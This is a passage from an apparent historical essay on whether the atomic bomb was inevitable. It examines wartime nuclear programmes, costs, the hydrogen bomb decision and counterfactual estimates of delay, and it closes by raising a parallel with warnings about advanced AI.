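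A British bomb before 1946 looks very unlikely had Britain worked on its own. A project that turned out to cost twenty or forty times its estimate would have had to pass many reviews during the worst years of the war. Nobody can be certain that Britain would have failed, because it joined the American project. Churchill might have kept paying as the cost rose, or built the plants in Canada.

### Japan

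Japan had excellent equipment. Yoshio Nishina, who had worked with Bohr in Copenhagen, built one of the first cyclotrons outside the United States. But unlike Szilard or Harteck, he did not go to his government. Plokhy writes that in the summer of 1940 Nishina happened to share a train with General Takeo Yasuda, the head of an army research institute, and their conversation got Yasuda interested in the military uses of fission. That October one of Yasuda's officers reported that Japan had access to enough uranium. Yasuda circulated the report widely and openly within the government, and waited until April 1941 to ask Nishina for a feasibility study.

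Japan's programme grew to about 100 researchers. Melber (2023) reports in *The Race for the Atomic Bomb* that after the Japanese navy's defeat at Midway in June 1942, Admiral Yamamoto demanded an "epochal weapon" and Prime Minister Tojo called for faster work. But the scientists thought nuclear weapons would not decide the war, and the work remained scattered and poorly organised. Ord adds that Japan was seriously short of uranium, despite the officer's optimism. The evidence is thin because few documents about the programme have surfaced.

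Some writers claim that Germany and Japan got much further. In *New light on Hitler's bomb* (2005), Karlsch and Walker presented evidence, which they acknowledged was controversial, that German physicists had built and tested a nuclear device. Popp and colleagues reply that the bombs Karlsch had in mind relied on fusion and could not have worked, and that Alsos found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb. The investigator Robert Wilcox described a successful Japanese test at Hungnam, in what is now North Korea, on 12 August 1945. According to History News Network, he relied on an interview with a Japanese counter-intelligence agent, and the historian Walter Grunden questions the story. A fission bomb needs kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody has found a plant in either country that could have made them.

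### The Soviet Union and its spies

Soviet physicists were among the best informed in the world, but it was a newspaper that got their government to act. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* reported that Germany had ordered every scientist in the field to work on uranium and nothing else. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, posted the article to his father Vladimir, an eminent mineralogist in the Soviet Union. Vladimir wrote to the Academy of Sciences and then to a deputy premier, and by the end of July the academy had a uranium commission. (Ord dates an official programme to 1939.)

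In October 1940, two physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, proposed a bomb in which explosives would suddenly remove the barriers between separate portions of uranium. Military experts rejected it in January 1941, and the head of the uranium commission did the same in April, calling atomic energy "a more or less distant aim". The German invasion in June stopped the research.

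Soviet intelligence had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, about as early as the American scientists did. But the Germans were besieging Leningrad and advancing on Moscow, and Stalin did not authorise new research until September 1942, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. In 1943 Igor Kurchatov's team had only a couple of tonnes of uranium. Stalin made the bomb a high-priority industrial project only after Hiroshima, and on 20 August 1945 he set up a special committee to run it. The Soviet Union had good information about a bomb, but it lacked the materials to build one, and its government would not pay for one while it was fighting for survival.

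The information still saved much time. Kurchatov kept receiving documents after the 1943 reports on reactors and plutonium, and in 1944 he noted that the latest batch came to about 3,000 pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1945. For a couple of years, Moscow learned about the Manhattan Project mainly through Britain, according to an interview at the Nuclear Museum.

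Ord gives the usual estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favors two years, mainly because Soviet physicists would otherwise have learned about plutonium more than two years later, from the report the Americans published in August 1945. By these estimates, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spies, instead of 1949.

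But this estimate assumes that the Americans still built their bomb, published their report and showed at Hiroshima that the weapon worked. If they had done none of this, the Soviet Union would have lost much more than two years. Kurchatov also thought that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year on his first plutonium reactor, though some of that year may overlap with the time saved by spying.

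### Five programmes that were not independent

Without the American project, there would almost certainly have been no atomic bomb by August 1945. Germany is the best evidence, because its army decided against a bomb without knowing what the Americans were doing, and would presumably have decided the same if there had been no American project. Britain is weaker evidence, since it gave up building its own bomb during the war largely because it could join the American effort.

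The same programmes strongly suggest that someone would eventually have built a bomb. By 1941 six governments, including the American one, had at least looked into fission, and a country could get closer to a bomb without intending to. The German navy, for example, wanted reactors to drive submarines. Bernstein thinks German scientists would certainly have had a reactor within a few years if the war had gone on, and any reactor running on natural uranium makes plutonium.

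The programmes, though, started at about the same time partly because physicists everywhere had read the same papers, including the French one of April 1939, so they can't be treated as separate experiments that all gave the same result. None of the other governments needed Szilard's letter, but if he had managed to keep fission research out of the journals, he could have delayed several of their programmes at once.

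The countries also reacted to one another, often on the basis of rumours. The Soviet Union set up its commission because of an American journalist's exaggerated account of German research. Heisenberg later said that the German government became interested in fission after hearing, around the start of the war, that the American military was funding work on it. Plokhy cannot tell what news Heisenberg meant, because Washington had not yet allocated any money for a bomb. The British and Americans feared a German bomb for years, yet Ord finds that they did surprisingly little spying to find out whether there was one. In August 1942 Fuchs and Peierls surveyed recent German papers and saw little to alarm them. In 1944 Oppenheimer was struck by how far behind one German paper seemed, but warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

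The failures had causes in common too. German armies ended the French programme and interrupted the Soviet one, so the war that gave governments a reason to want a bomb also stopped some of them from working on it. This affects the earlier calculation, which gave about a 67% chance of at least one bomb if five countries each had an independent 20% chance of building one. Suppose instead that they would build one only during a long war between great powers, that such a war has a 50% chance of happening, and that each country would then have an independent 40% chance. Each country's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance of at least one bomb falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show that five programmes with a common cause are weaker evidence for inevitability than five independent ones.

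The German and Japanese nuclear projects came closest to being independent of each other. The two countries were allies, but Plokhy found no exchange of information between the projects. Scientists in both countries concluded that a bomb would not affect the war. Both governments had strong reason to want a decisive weapon in a war they went on to lose, but neither overruled its scientists and committed the money and people that a serious attempt needed.

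## Would anyone have paid for a bomb without the war?

A government at peace would have had even less reason than Germany or Japan to pay the enormous cost of a bomb. The American programme had spent $1.83 billion by August 1945. Ord calculates that spending peaked at about 0.4% of the country's output in 1944 and totalled about 0.75% of one year's output. In June 1944 the project employed just over 125,000 people, about one in 500 working Americans. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so about 500,000 people worked on it in all.

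Very little of the money went on science:

| Expense | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mostly plants for separating uranium-235 | 60% |
| Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Los Alamos and the other research together accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's spending. About two thirds of the money went on construction rather than operation. Scientists cost relatively little, but they were scarce. Between 6,000 and 10,000 of them took part, and Ord thinks no country could have found many more good ones in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war.

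The bomb was a small part of American war spending. It cost nearly $2 billion, while the United States spent $296 billion on the war, so the bomb cost about as much as nine days of fighting. Clothing cost nearly three times as much. In peacetime, there would have been no war budget to make such a gamble look small.

A peacetime programme could have been much cheaper, though, because the Americans paid heavily for speed. They pursued both uranium and plutonium bombs, and Ord finds that the uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs. If a government had pursued only plutonium, at a third of the total cost, and spread the work over ten years, it would have spent an average of about 0.025% of 1944 output a year, one sixteenth of the wartime peak. This estimate is rough and probably too low, since nobody in 1940 knew that plutonium would be cheaper. But it suggests that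 a rich country could have afforded a slow programme if its government had wanted a bomb.

Separating uranium would also have become cheaper. During the war, American, British and Soviet engineers gave up on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them working with fairly minor changes that used existing engineering. According to Ord, centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

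### Paying before anyone knew it would work

Before August 1945, no government could be sure that an atomic bomb was feasible. Ord calls this "a single bit of information", but an important one, because officials did not know even roughly how much a bomb would cost, or whether it would take years or decades. He compares their position to an all-pay auction, in which even the losers have to pay what they bid. A government that spent $500 million on a bomb that needed $2 billion would have got nothing for its money.

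The problem can be put as a simple inequality. Let *V* be what a bomb would be worth to a government, *C* what it would cost, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. The attempt is worth making only if *pV* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *V*

If a bomb costs $2 billion and the government values it at $10 billion, the project is worth paying for only if its chance of success is better than one in five. An official who puts the chance at one in ten is right to refuse. After Hiroshima, the same official would have put it close to one and been right to agree, even if the cost and the value had not changed.

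War affects both sides of this inequality. It makes a powerful weapon more valuable, but it also sets a deadline, so *p* becomes the chance of having a bomb before the war ends. The German army turned the bomb down largely because of the deadline. A peacetime government would not have had that reason to refuse, but it would also have had less to gain.

A cautious government could have reduced its doubts gradually. *FDR and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) traces three steps by which Roosevelt did something like this between 1939 and mid-1942. By September 1942 the programme had spent less than 1% of its eventual total, and Fermi's reactor ran that December. A peacetime government could have afforded research on about that scale, which would have settled whether a chain reaction was possible.

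The Americans could not test a bomb until they had kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, and the sites that made them, Oak Ridge and Hanford, took 80% of the Manhattan Project's money. Somebody therefore had to pay most of the cost of a bomb before anyone could know whether it would explode. The United States did, and after the bombing of Hiroshima every other government knew that a bomb could work without having paid to find out.

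### The bombs that came after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. None of them was fighting a world war. Britain was still rationing food when it tested its bomb, and China was one of the poorest countries in the world. If these countries could find the money, the United States could have found it too.

But all four knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which makes them weak evidence that anyone would have built the first one. They also had a motive that no government had in 1939, because somebody else already had the bomb. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years. It took four years and six weeks. The scientists predicted this so well partly because they could assume that Stalin would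 pay.

The four later programmes are strong evidence that once one country had built a bomb, another would too. They also suggest that doubt about whether a bomb could be built would have been a bigger obstacle for the first country than cost.

### Countries that started and stopped

Most governments that have considered nuclear weapons never built any. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that have at least explored the idea since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched a weapons programme, and ten, about a third of the 31, acquired weapons they could deliver. Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen programmes, which does not change that proportion.

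By Bleek's count, nearly half of the thirty states that considered or pursued nuclear weapons never had a weapons programme. An American Academy of Arts and Sciences essay (2023) therefore overstates the figures when it says that more than thirty states "initiated" programmes and only ten got the bomb. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's data, classes a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders are exploring whether to acquire them, or are building up its capabilities without a dedicated programme. It classes a country as "pursuing" them only if it has an active programme.

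Forecasters have repeatedly expected more countries to build nuclear weapons than did. After India's test in 1974, according to the history site Bunk, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, and Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* counts nine countries that have them today.

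These cases count against Barak's claim that "what can be built will be built" when it is applied to each country, but less against the idea that somebody would have built the first bomb. Many of the countries that stopped did so partly because other countries had nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* describes how, after China's test in 1964, American governments decided to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons even to friendly countries. They worked with the Soviet Union on what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, put pressure on their allies, and promised to defend them. If nobody had ever built a bomb, countries would have had no treaty against it and no nuclear-armed ally to rely on, but also no nuclear-armed enemy to fear, so it is hard to say whether more or fewer of them would have gone ahead.

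The record before Hiroshima is small but more relevant, because governments did not yet know whether a bomb would work. Six of them looked into it, and only one built a bomb, during a world war.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American hydrogen bomb is the closest thing to a test of whether a government would pay for an unproven nuclear weapon without a world war. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which supplies much of its energy. York writes that by 1949 American physicists had worked on the theory for seven years, but that the work had never had high priority and had produced nothing practical.

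The first Soviet atomic test changed this. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and Fermi and Rabi were members. They estimated that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the bomb within five years. They could not say what it would cost, or whether it would destroy more for each dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. They also warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked.

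The advisers opposed the crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, mainly on moral grounds. Most of them signed a statement that mankind would be "far better off not to have a demonstration of the feasibility" of such a weapon until world opinion had changed. They understood that Hiroshima had shown the Soviet Union that an atomic bomb could work, and they did not want to show it that a hydrogen bomb could too.

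President Truman overruled them. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and according to The New York Review of Books he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. In the announcement, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he justified the decision by saying that the country had to be able to defend itself "against any possible aggressor". His government was cutting defence spending at the time. The cuts continued even after the Soviet test, according to *Making the H-Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first full-scale American device exploded on 1 November 1952 with the force of about ten million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

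Truman committed the United States to developing a hydrogen bomb in peacetime, although his advisers thought it only somewhat more likely than not to work. The Soviet Union started a high-priority programme at about the same time, also before anyone had exploded a hydrogen bomb. Governments would evidently pay for a weapon without a world war or proof that it would work.

But Truman had advantages that Roosevelt lacked in 1939. He already had laboratories, plants and a working fission bomb, so the hydrogen bomb needed much less new industry. Physicists had also been right about the fission bomb, which had once seemed impossible, so it was easier to believe them about the hydrogen bomb. Truman gave his orders in peacetime, but the Korean War began that June, so most of the work took place during a war.

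From 1945 to 1949, the United States government gave the hydrogen bomb low priority, even though the country was the richest in the world, had the people and laboratories to work on it, and Edward Teller was pressing for it. No other country had nuclear weapons during those years, and the government changed its mind about five months after the Soviet test in 1949. This suggests that scientific interest alone would not have produced a large weapons programme, though the comparison is imperfect because a country with atomic bombs had less need for a bigger one than a country without any had for its first.

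| Programme | Proof that it would work | Nuclear-armed rival | Major war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fission bomb, 1939–42 | No | No | Yes | The army turned it down |
| American fission bomb, 1941–45 | No | No, but the Americans feared one | Yes | Built |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1945–49 | No | No | No | Low priority |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1950–52 | No | Yes | Korea, from June 1950 | Built |
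| Soviet fission bomb, 1945–49 | Yes | Yes | No | Built |

In each case that ended with a bomb, the government either faced a rival with nuclear weapons or feared that it soon would. Proof mattered less, since the Americans twice went ahead without it.

Proof that a weapon was possible could still save a rival time. York imagined what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers' recommendation and the Soviet Union had carried on regardless. In the version he thought most probable, the first large Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come in 1957 or 1958 instead of November 1955, because Soviet physicists would not have learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed. On this estimate, the test saved the Soviet Union two or three years, even though it was already trying to build the weapon.

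Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, finds York's timelines useful but points out that they leave out whether Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam would have found the design that worked without the crash programme. They found it in March 1951, while the programme was under way. If they would not have found it otherwise, the American hydrogen bomb could have come later than York supposed.

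### Which peace?

Whether anyone would have paid for an atomic bomb in peacetime depends on what else would have been different. Yglesias, in Slow Boring, imagines that the German government that took office in 1930 successfully fought the Depression, so the Nazis never came to power. The physicists then stay in Europe, the United States remains fairly isolationist, and nobody who hears about fission in 1939 thinks the government should spend heavily on it. This seems right, and a bomb in the 1940s would have been very unlikely.

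But silence about fission would not have prevented the war, and it might have left the world in 1945 with no bomb, a victorious Soviet army in the middle of Europe, and an American government that would soon fear that army. York lists the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the Communist takeovers in Czechoslovakia and China among the events that alarmed Americans before the Soviet test. Neither side would have had a bomb for the other to copy, but each would have known about fission and had good reason to suspect the other of working on it. Fear of a Soviet bomb could have led the American government to pay for its own, as the mistaken fear of a German bomb did in 1941, although officials would have had to take the physicists' word that the weapon was possible.

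### Reactors first

A country could also have got most of the way to a bomb without deciding to build one. Ord notes that all five great powers started work on reactors before they knew that a reactor could make material for a bomb. They were interested in reactors for research and power, and that interest would have continued in peacetime.

Yglesias imagines several research reactors in the years after the discovery of fission, then a slow search for a way to make electricity cheaply. Military uses would have come later, much as engineers developed the internal combustion engine for other purposes before anyone put it in a tank. By then, chemists would almost certainly have discovered plutonium, since the Berkeley group found it with a cyclotron, without needing a reactor. A government with nuclear power stations would have had plutonium in its used fuel. Extracting it would have required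 a heavily shielded chemical plant, but not a complex like Oak Ridge. *C* in the earlier inequality would therefore have been much smaller, so even a sceptical government might have thought a bomb worth trying.

Today very few countries use civil nuclear power as a route to weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) accepts that civil nuclear power makes a country more able to build weapons, but argues that it also creates political restraints. Other governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme alongside a civil one, and a country with a nuclear industry has more to lose from sanctions. These restraints exist largely because governments have worried since the beginning of the nuclear age that reactors would lead to bombs, which the article compares to a self-defeating prophecy. In a world that had never seen a nuclear explosion, few governments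 would have had that worry, and there would have been no inspectors or sanctions. Civil reactors would therefore have been more likely to lead to weapons than they are now.

Reactors might also have made it easier to put off building a bomb. The Rising Powers Initiative describes a statistical study of nuclear latency, the ability of a country without a bomb to build one. In that study, latency made countries more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but it also made those with weapons programmes more likely to give them up, because they could restart cheaply. Several countries with reactors might, for the same reason, have waited years, until one of them lost confidence in the others.

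They would also have met a technical problem that nearly stopped the Americans. Some of the plutonium in a reactor absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove. It tends to start the chain reaction too early, so a bomb made by firing one piece of plutonium at another would fizzle. The Americans had to compress the plutonium by implosion instead, which was extremely difficult. Ord thinks that if they had foreseen the problem, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether. A peacetime team would have worked without the pressure of a deadline, but it could have returned to the problem as often as it liked.

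### The accident of timing

The American programme depended on physicists discovering fission just before a world war. They might have discovered it years earlier if anyone had followed up Ida Noddack's 1934 suggestion that Fermi's uranium was breaking into large pieces. Pearson gives some reasons why nobody did. Noddack and her husband Walter had helped discover rhenium but had also wrongly claimed to have found element 43, and Fermi's colleague Emilio Segrè later suggested that this made people distrust her. She also published in a journal few physicists read.

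Testing Noddack's idea would have been easy. The experiment Frisch used to detect the fragments in January 1939 would have been no harder in 1935. Fermi could also have calculated, from what physicists already knew about nuclear energies, that a uranium nucleus would release an enormous amount of energy and some free neutrons if it split. Pearson is sure that Szilard, who was already looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, would have pursued Noddack's suggestion if he had heard of it. A change as small as Szilard picking up a chemistry journal could have been enough for fission to be discovered in 1935.

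Pearson thinks that if physicists had discovered fission even two years earlier, the war would almost certainly have been different, but he doesn't try to predict how. It might have become nuclear sooner. Fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented the war, which could have left the Nazis in power, or started it earlier, with each side trying to bomb the other's nuclear plants.

The bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, but Ord counts only the last three of those years as a major commitment, and they were years of war. Discovering fission in 1935 would therefore probably not have produced a bomb by 1941 or 1942. Peacetime governments in the late 1930s would probably have paid for some research and little else. But they would have entered the war knowing much more, because physicists would have had four more years to publish openly. By 1939, physicists might well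 have discovered plutonium, built a reactor and calculated the critical mass of uranium-235. If a government had then made the kind of effort the Americans began in 1942, it could have had a bomb by about 1943.

That government might not have been American. In 1935 Fermi was still in Rome, and Hahn, Meitner and Strassmann were working together in Berlin. Germany was rearming and already spending heavily on weapons. Four more years of research would have weakened the German army's objection that a bomb would come too late. Germany would still have struggled to build the plants, but an earlier discovery would have been more dangerous than the actual one.

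A later discovery would have had the opposite effect. If Hahn and Strassmann had found barium in the autumn of 1939, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the first American bomb would have been ready in the spring of 1946. The Americans might have made up some of those months, since they lost so much time with the Uranium Committee, but they could hardly have made up a delay of two years. By 1941 many of the best physicists in Britain and the United States were working on radar, and a new and puzzling uranium result would have had to compete for their time with weapons they could finish.

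The discovery of fission and the outbreak of war were independent events. Physicists came to fission by following up the discovery of the neutron in 1932, and Hitler would have invaded Poland in September 1939 whether or not anyone knew about fission. The Nazis drove many physicists to countries that later built the bomb, but they did not cause Hahn and Strassmann to find barium in irradiated uranium in December 1938. If anything, they slowed the work in Berlin by forcing Meitner to leave. If fission had been discovered a couple of years later, it would probably still have been a subject of laboratory research when the war ended, and the first government to seriously consider a bomb would have done so in peacetime, without Hiroshima to show that it worked.

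## How long a delay could silence have bought?

Silence could delay the bomb mainly by delaying the moment when a government committed itself to building one. Wellerstein (2013), in *Little boxes of doom*, argues that the date of the first bombs depended above all on when serious production began. If the Americans had been convinced in 1940 and not 1941, he thinks, they might have had a bomb by July 1944. That suggests a simple model:

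date of the first bomb = date of full commitment + building time

The estimate below applies this model to three silences of 1939 and 1940. It is not a historian's finding, and several of its inputs are judgements that readers may want to replace with their own.

### Building time in war and in peace

Ord dates the full American commitment to September 1942, when General Groves took charge. The Americans bombed Hiroshima 35 months later.

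Two countries then built bombs in peacetime. Stalin made the bomb a priority in August 1945 and had one 48 months later, in August 1949. British ministers formally decided on a bomb in January 1947 and tested it 69 months later, in October 1952. Counting from the end of the war would make that 86 months, but Britain had not yet decided to build a weapon for the first part of that period. On these figures, a peacetime programme takes 1.4 to 2 times as long as the American one did.

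Neither country is a good stand-in for the United States. Both knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and spies saved Soviet physicists a year or two. Without the spies, they might have needed 60 to 72 months. But the United States was far richer than either country. These differences bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the range of 1.4 to 2 is probably wide enough to cover them.

The model also assumes that each month lost before September 1942 delays the bomb by a month. The Americans might have made up some of that time. Ord notes that they could put more money into whichever type of bomb was falling behind, which partly explains why they used a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb within three days of each other. But they had little slack. Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that in late 1942 Bush expected production to start around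 the end of 1944 and to cost $400 million. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, and the project cost about five times as much.

### When would Japan have surrendered?

The slower peacetime rate applies only after the end of the war, so the estimate depends on when Japan would have surrendered without the bomb. American forces planned to land on Kyushu on 1 November 1945 and, according to Air Force Magazine's *Japan's Last Ditch Force* (2020), on Honshu on 1 March 1946.

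The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), an official study of the air war, gave the best-known answer. It concluded that without the atomic bombs Japan would have surrendered "certainly prior to 31 December 1945" and "in all probability" before 1 November, the planned date of the first landing, even if the Soviet Union had stayed out of the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan* points out that this forecast assumed a much heavier bombing campaign, which was about to begin.

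Historians no longer put much weight on the Survey's date. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, accepts the historian Barton Bernstein's finding that the Survey's own evidence contradicts the date, because the Japanese officials it interviewed stressed the bombs and the Soviet attack. Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack alone would have ended the war "almost certainly before November 1". Japan's leaders were hoping that Moscow would arrange a negotiated peace, and the day after Hiroshima the foreign minister was still cabling his ambassador in Moscow for an answer. The army's plan to defend the home islands also relied on Soviet neutrality. The Soviet attack ended the hope of mediation and undermined the army's plan. Sadao Asada, one of the historians Hasegawa was answering, thought Japan might still have been fighting in November.

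Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, is more cautious. Softer surrender terms and a Soviet attack, on top of the blockade and bombing, "might well" have brought surrender before November. Figures for Japan's oil or aircraft cannot prove this, because surrender is a political decision that leaders often put off long after they have lost. Ord doubts that the Soviet Union would have attacked at all without Hiroshima, but this seems too strong, since Stalin had promised at Yalta to join the war within about three months of Germany's defeat.

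The invasion date was uncertain. HistoryNet reports that by early August planners were having second thoughts about invading Kyushu, because intelligence showed twice as many Japanese troops and four times as many aircraft there as they had expected. But Bernstein notes that they did not change the plan.

A reasonable working assumption is that Japan would have surrendered on 1 November 1945 without the bomb, with early September and the following March as the early and late alternatives. On that assumption, the bomb was ready less than three months before the war would have ended without it.

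### Three silences, month by month

**If Joliot agrees to secrecy in April 1939**, German officials take up fission between July and October instead of in April. The war still begins in September, and British and American physicists still read one another's manuscripts, so the low estimate is no delay. The high estimate is three months. It assumes that Peierls comes to the subject a few months late because the news from Berlin is less alarming and fewer papers on critical mass have been published. He and Frisch then finish their calculation in about June 1940, the MAUD report follows in October 1941, Bush goes to Roosevelt in January 1942, and full commitment moves from September to December 1942. The delay could easily be shorter, because the attack on Pearl Harbor would still have come when it did and hurried everybody along.

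**If Einstein's letter had never been sent**, the $6,000 of February 1940 would not have arrived, and Fermi and Anderson would have made their carbon measurements that summer instead of in the spring. Bush would still have set up his research committee in June and received the British draft through his London office in July 1941. Wellerstein thinks the timetable would hardly have changed, but he mentioned one possible cost to Grace: other war work might have tied up some physicists if nobody had told them about uranium. The low estimate of the delay is again zero, and two months seems a generous high one.

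**If Frisch and Peierls had written nothing in 1940**, there would have been no MAUD report in July 1941, and Bush would have returned to the question around the time of Pearl Harbor with only the two American reviews and no convincing bomb design. In the low case, somebody in America would have used the new measurements of uranium-235 to work out the fast-neutron bomb in the first half of 1942, other physicists would have checked the result, and full commitment would have come in March 1943, six months late. In the high case, nobody would have persuaded Bush until Fermi had a working reactor. Fermi got his running in December 1942 with money from the all-out effort. On a smaller budget he might have needed another year, which would put full commitment in about March 1944, eighteen months late.

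| Case | Slip in commitment | Full commitment | Bomb at the wartime rate | Bomb if the war ends on 1 November 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | None | September 1942 | August 1945 | August 1945 |
| Joliot agrees | 0 to 3 months | September to December 1942 | August to November 1945 | August to November 1945 |
| No Einstein letter | 0 to 2 months | September to November 1942 | August to October 1945 | August to October 1945 |
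| No Frisch–Peierls memorandum | 6 to 18 months | March 1943 to March 1944 | February 1946 to February 1947 | March 1946 to May 1948 |

By the high estimate, Joliot's agreement to stay silent would have delayed the bomb until almost exactly the end of the war. It could have kept the bomb from being used, but only if nearly every uncertain step had gone slowly.

### Past the end of the war

Let *D* be the date when the bomb would be ready at the wartime rate, *T* the date of Japan's surrender, and *r* the ratio of peacetime to wartime building time, between 1.4 and 2. If *D* falls after *T*, the remaining work takes *r* times as long, and the bomb is ready at

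*T* + *r*(*D* − *T*)

In the low case for Frisch and Peierls, *D* is February 1946, so three months of work remain in November 1945. That work takes four to six months, and the bomb arrives between March and May 1946. In the high case, fifteen months of work remain. That work takes 21 to 30 months, so the bomb arrives between August 1947 and May 1948, and an eighteen-month slip becomes a delay of two to almost three years.

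The slower rate alone would not turn a delay of a few months into one of years. That would happen only if the government stopped the project or refused to start it.

A government that had nearly finished a bomb would probably not have stopped. Ord quotes Szilard's recollection that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, worried that Congress would ask what it had got for its two billion dollars. The Americans had started their project for fear of a German bomb, but Makhijani (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* that they sped it up after December 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no viable bomb project. They were still fighting Japan, so this is only moderate evidence about what they would have done in peacetime.

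A refusal to start is much easier to imagine. Suppose Bush had asked for full commitment in March 1944 and said honestly that the work would take about three years. Roosevelt would then have had reason to refuse, as the German army did in the winter of 1941–42, because the bomb would come too late for the war. The decision to build it would have had to wait for a new threat. If that threat had been the Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948, a peacetime programme of 48 to 69 months would have produced a bomb between June 1952 and March 1954. If it had been the Korean War, which began in June 1950, the dates would be June 1954 to March 1956. A slip of eighteen months could thus have grown into a delay of seven to ten and a half years. Silence could plausibly have delayed the bomb by a decade only if it had led to a refusal of this kind.

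The estimate therefore depends most on how likely a refusal was. If a late approval would have delayed the bomb by two years and a refusal by nine, a one in ten chance of refusal gives an average delay of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9, or 2.7 years. A one in two chance gives 5.5 years. No document can show how likely a refusal was, because nobody put the question to Roosevelt in 1944.

The next most important input is how long the Americans would have taken to do the Birmingham calculation themselves. Raising this from six months to eighteen adds 17 to 24 months to the estimated delay. In the eighteen-month case, raising *r* from 1.4 to 2 adds only about nine months, and moving the surrender from March 1946 to September 1945 adds about six.

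The surrender date matters far more to whether anyone would have dropped the bomb on Japan. If Japan had surrendered at the beginning of September, a one-month delay would have been enough to prevent the bombing, and Einstein's silence alone might have caused that delay. If Japan had fought on until March, the Americans could have lost six months and still had a bomb in time to use it.

### The chance that at least one country builds it

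So far the estimate has followed only the United States. Over a longer period other countries matter too, since any of them could have built the first bomb. If *n* countries decide independently and each has a chance *p* of building a bomb by a given date, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If the war had ended without a bomb, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France might each have built one later. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently had a 30% chance of doing so by 1955 and a 60% chance by 1970. The chance of at least one country building a bomb would then be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, by 1955, and 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, by 1970.

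But all four would have lived through the same international crises. Suppose that the postwar world is equally likely to be tense or calm. In a tense world each country has a 50% chance of building a bomb by 1955, and in a calm one a 10% chance, so the average is still 30%. The chance that at least one country builds a bomb is now the average of 1 − 0.5⁴ and 1 − 0.9⁴, which is 64%. If each country's chance by 1970 is 90% in a tense world and 30% in a calm one, the chance that at least one has built a bomb by then is 88%.

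| | By 1955 | By 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's own chance | 30% | 60% |
| At least one of four, deciding independently | 76% | 97% |
| At least one of four, sharing a tense or a calm world | 64% | 88% |
| At least one of four, if all always decide alike | 30% | 60% |

The shared cause most affects the unlikely outcome that nobody has a bomb by 1970, raising its chance from under 3% to 12%. It also makes adding countries matter less. With eight countries instead of four, the chance of a bomb by 1955 rises to 94% if they decide independently, but only to 78% if they all face the same tense or calm world.

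By the same formula, silence in only one of the four countries would have made little lasting difference. If its physicists had kept quiet and halved its chance of a bomb by 1955, from 30% to 15%, the chance of at least one bomb would have fallen only from 76% to 71%. Withholding publication was the only kind of silence that could have slowed all four countries at once, and halving the chance in each would have lowered the overall chance to 48%.

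But that needed every laboratory's consent. Ord connects this problem to the "unilateralist's curse", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. When any one of several people can act alone, the person most optimistic about the consequences decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the group should follow the median of its members' judgements, or vote. Fermi followed this rule when he gave way to Szilard and Teller in March 1939, but Joliot was in Paris and had no part in the vote.

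## Did warnings about AI change its date or only who builds it?

Szilard feared the atomic bomb but still urged the American government to look into it. Some people claim that artificial intelligence followed the same pattern, and that the people who first warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic also helped to found, fund and staff the companies now building it. If so, the warnings may have made advanced AI arrive sooner, or changed only who builds it.

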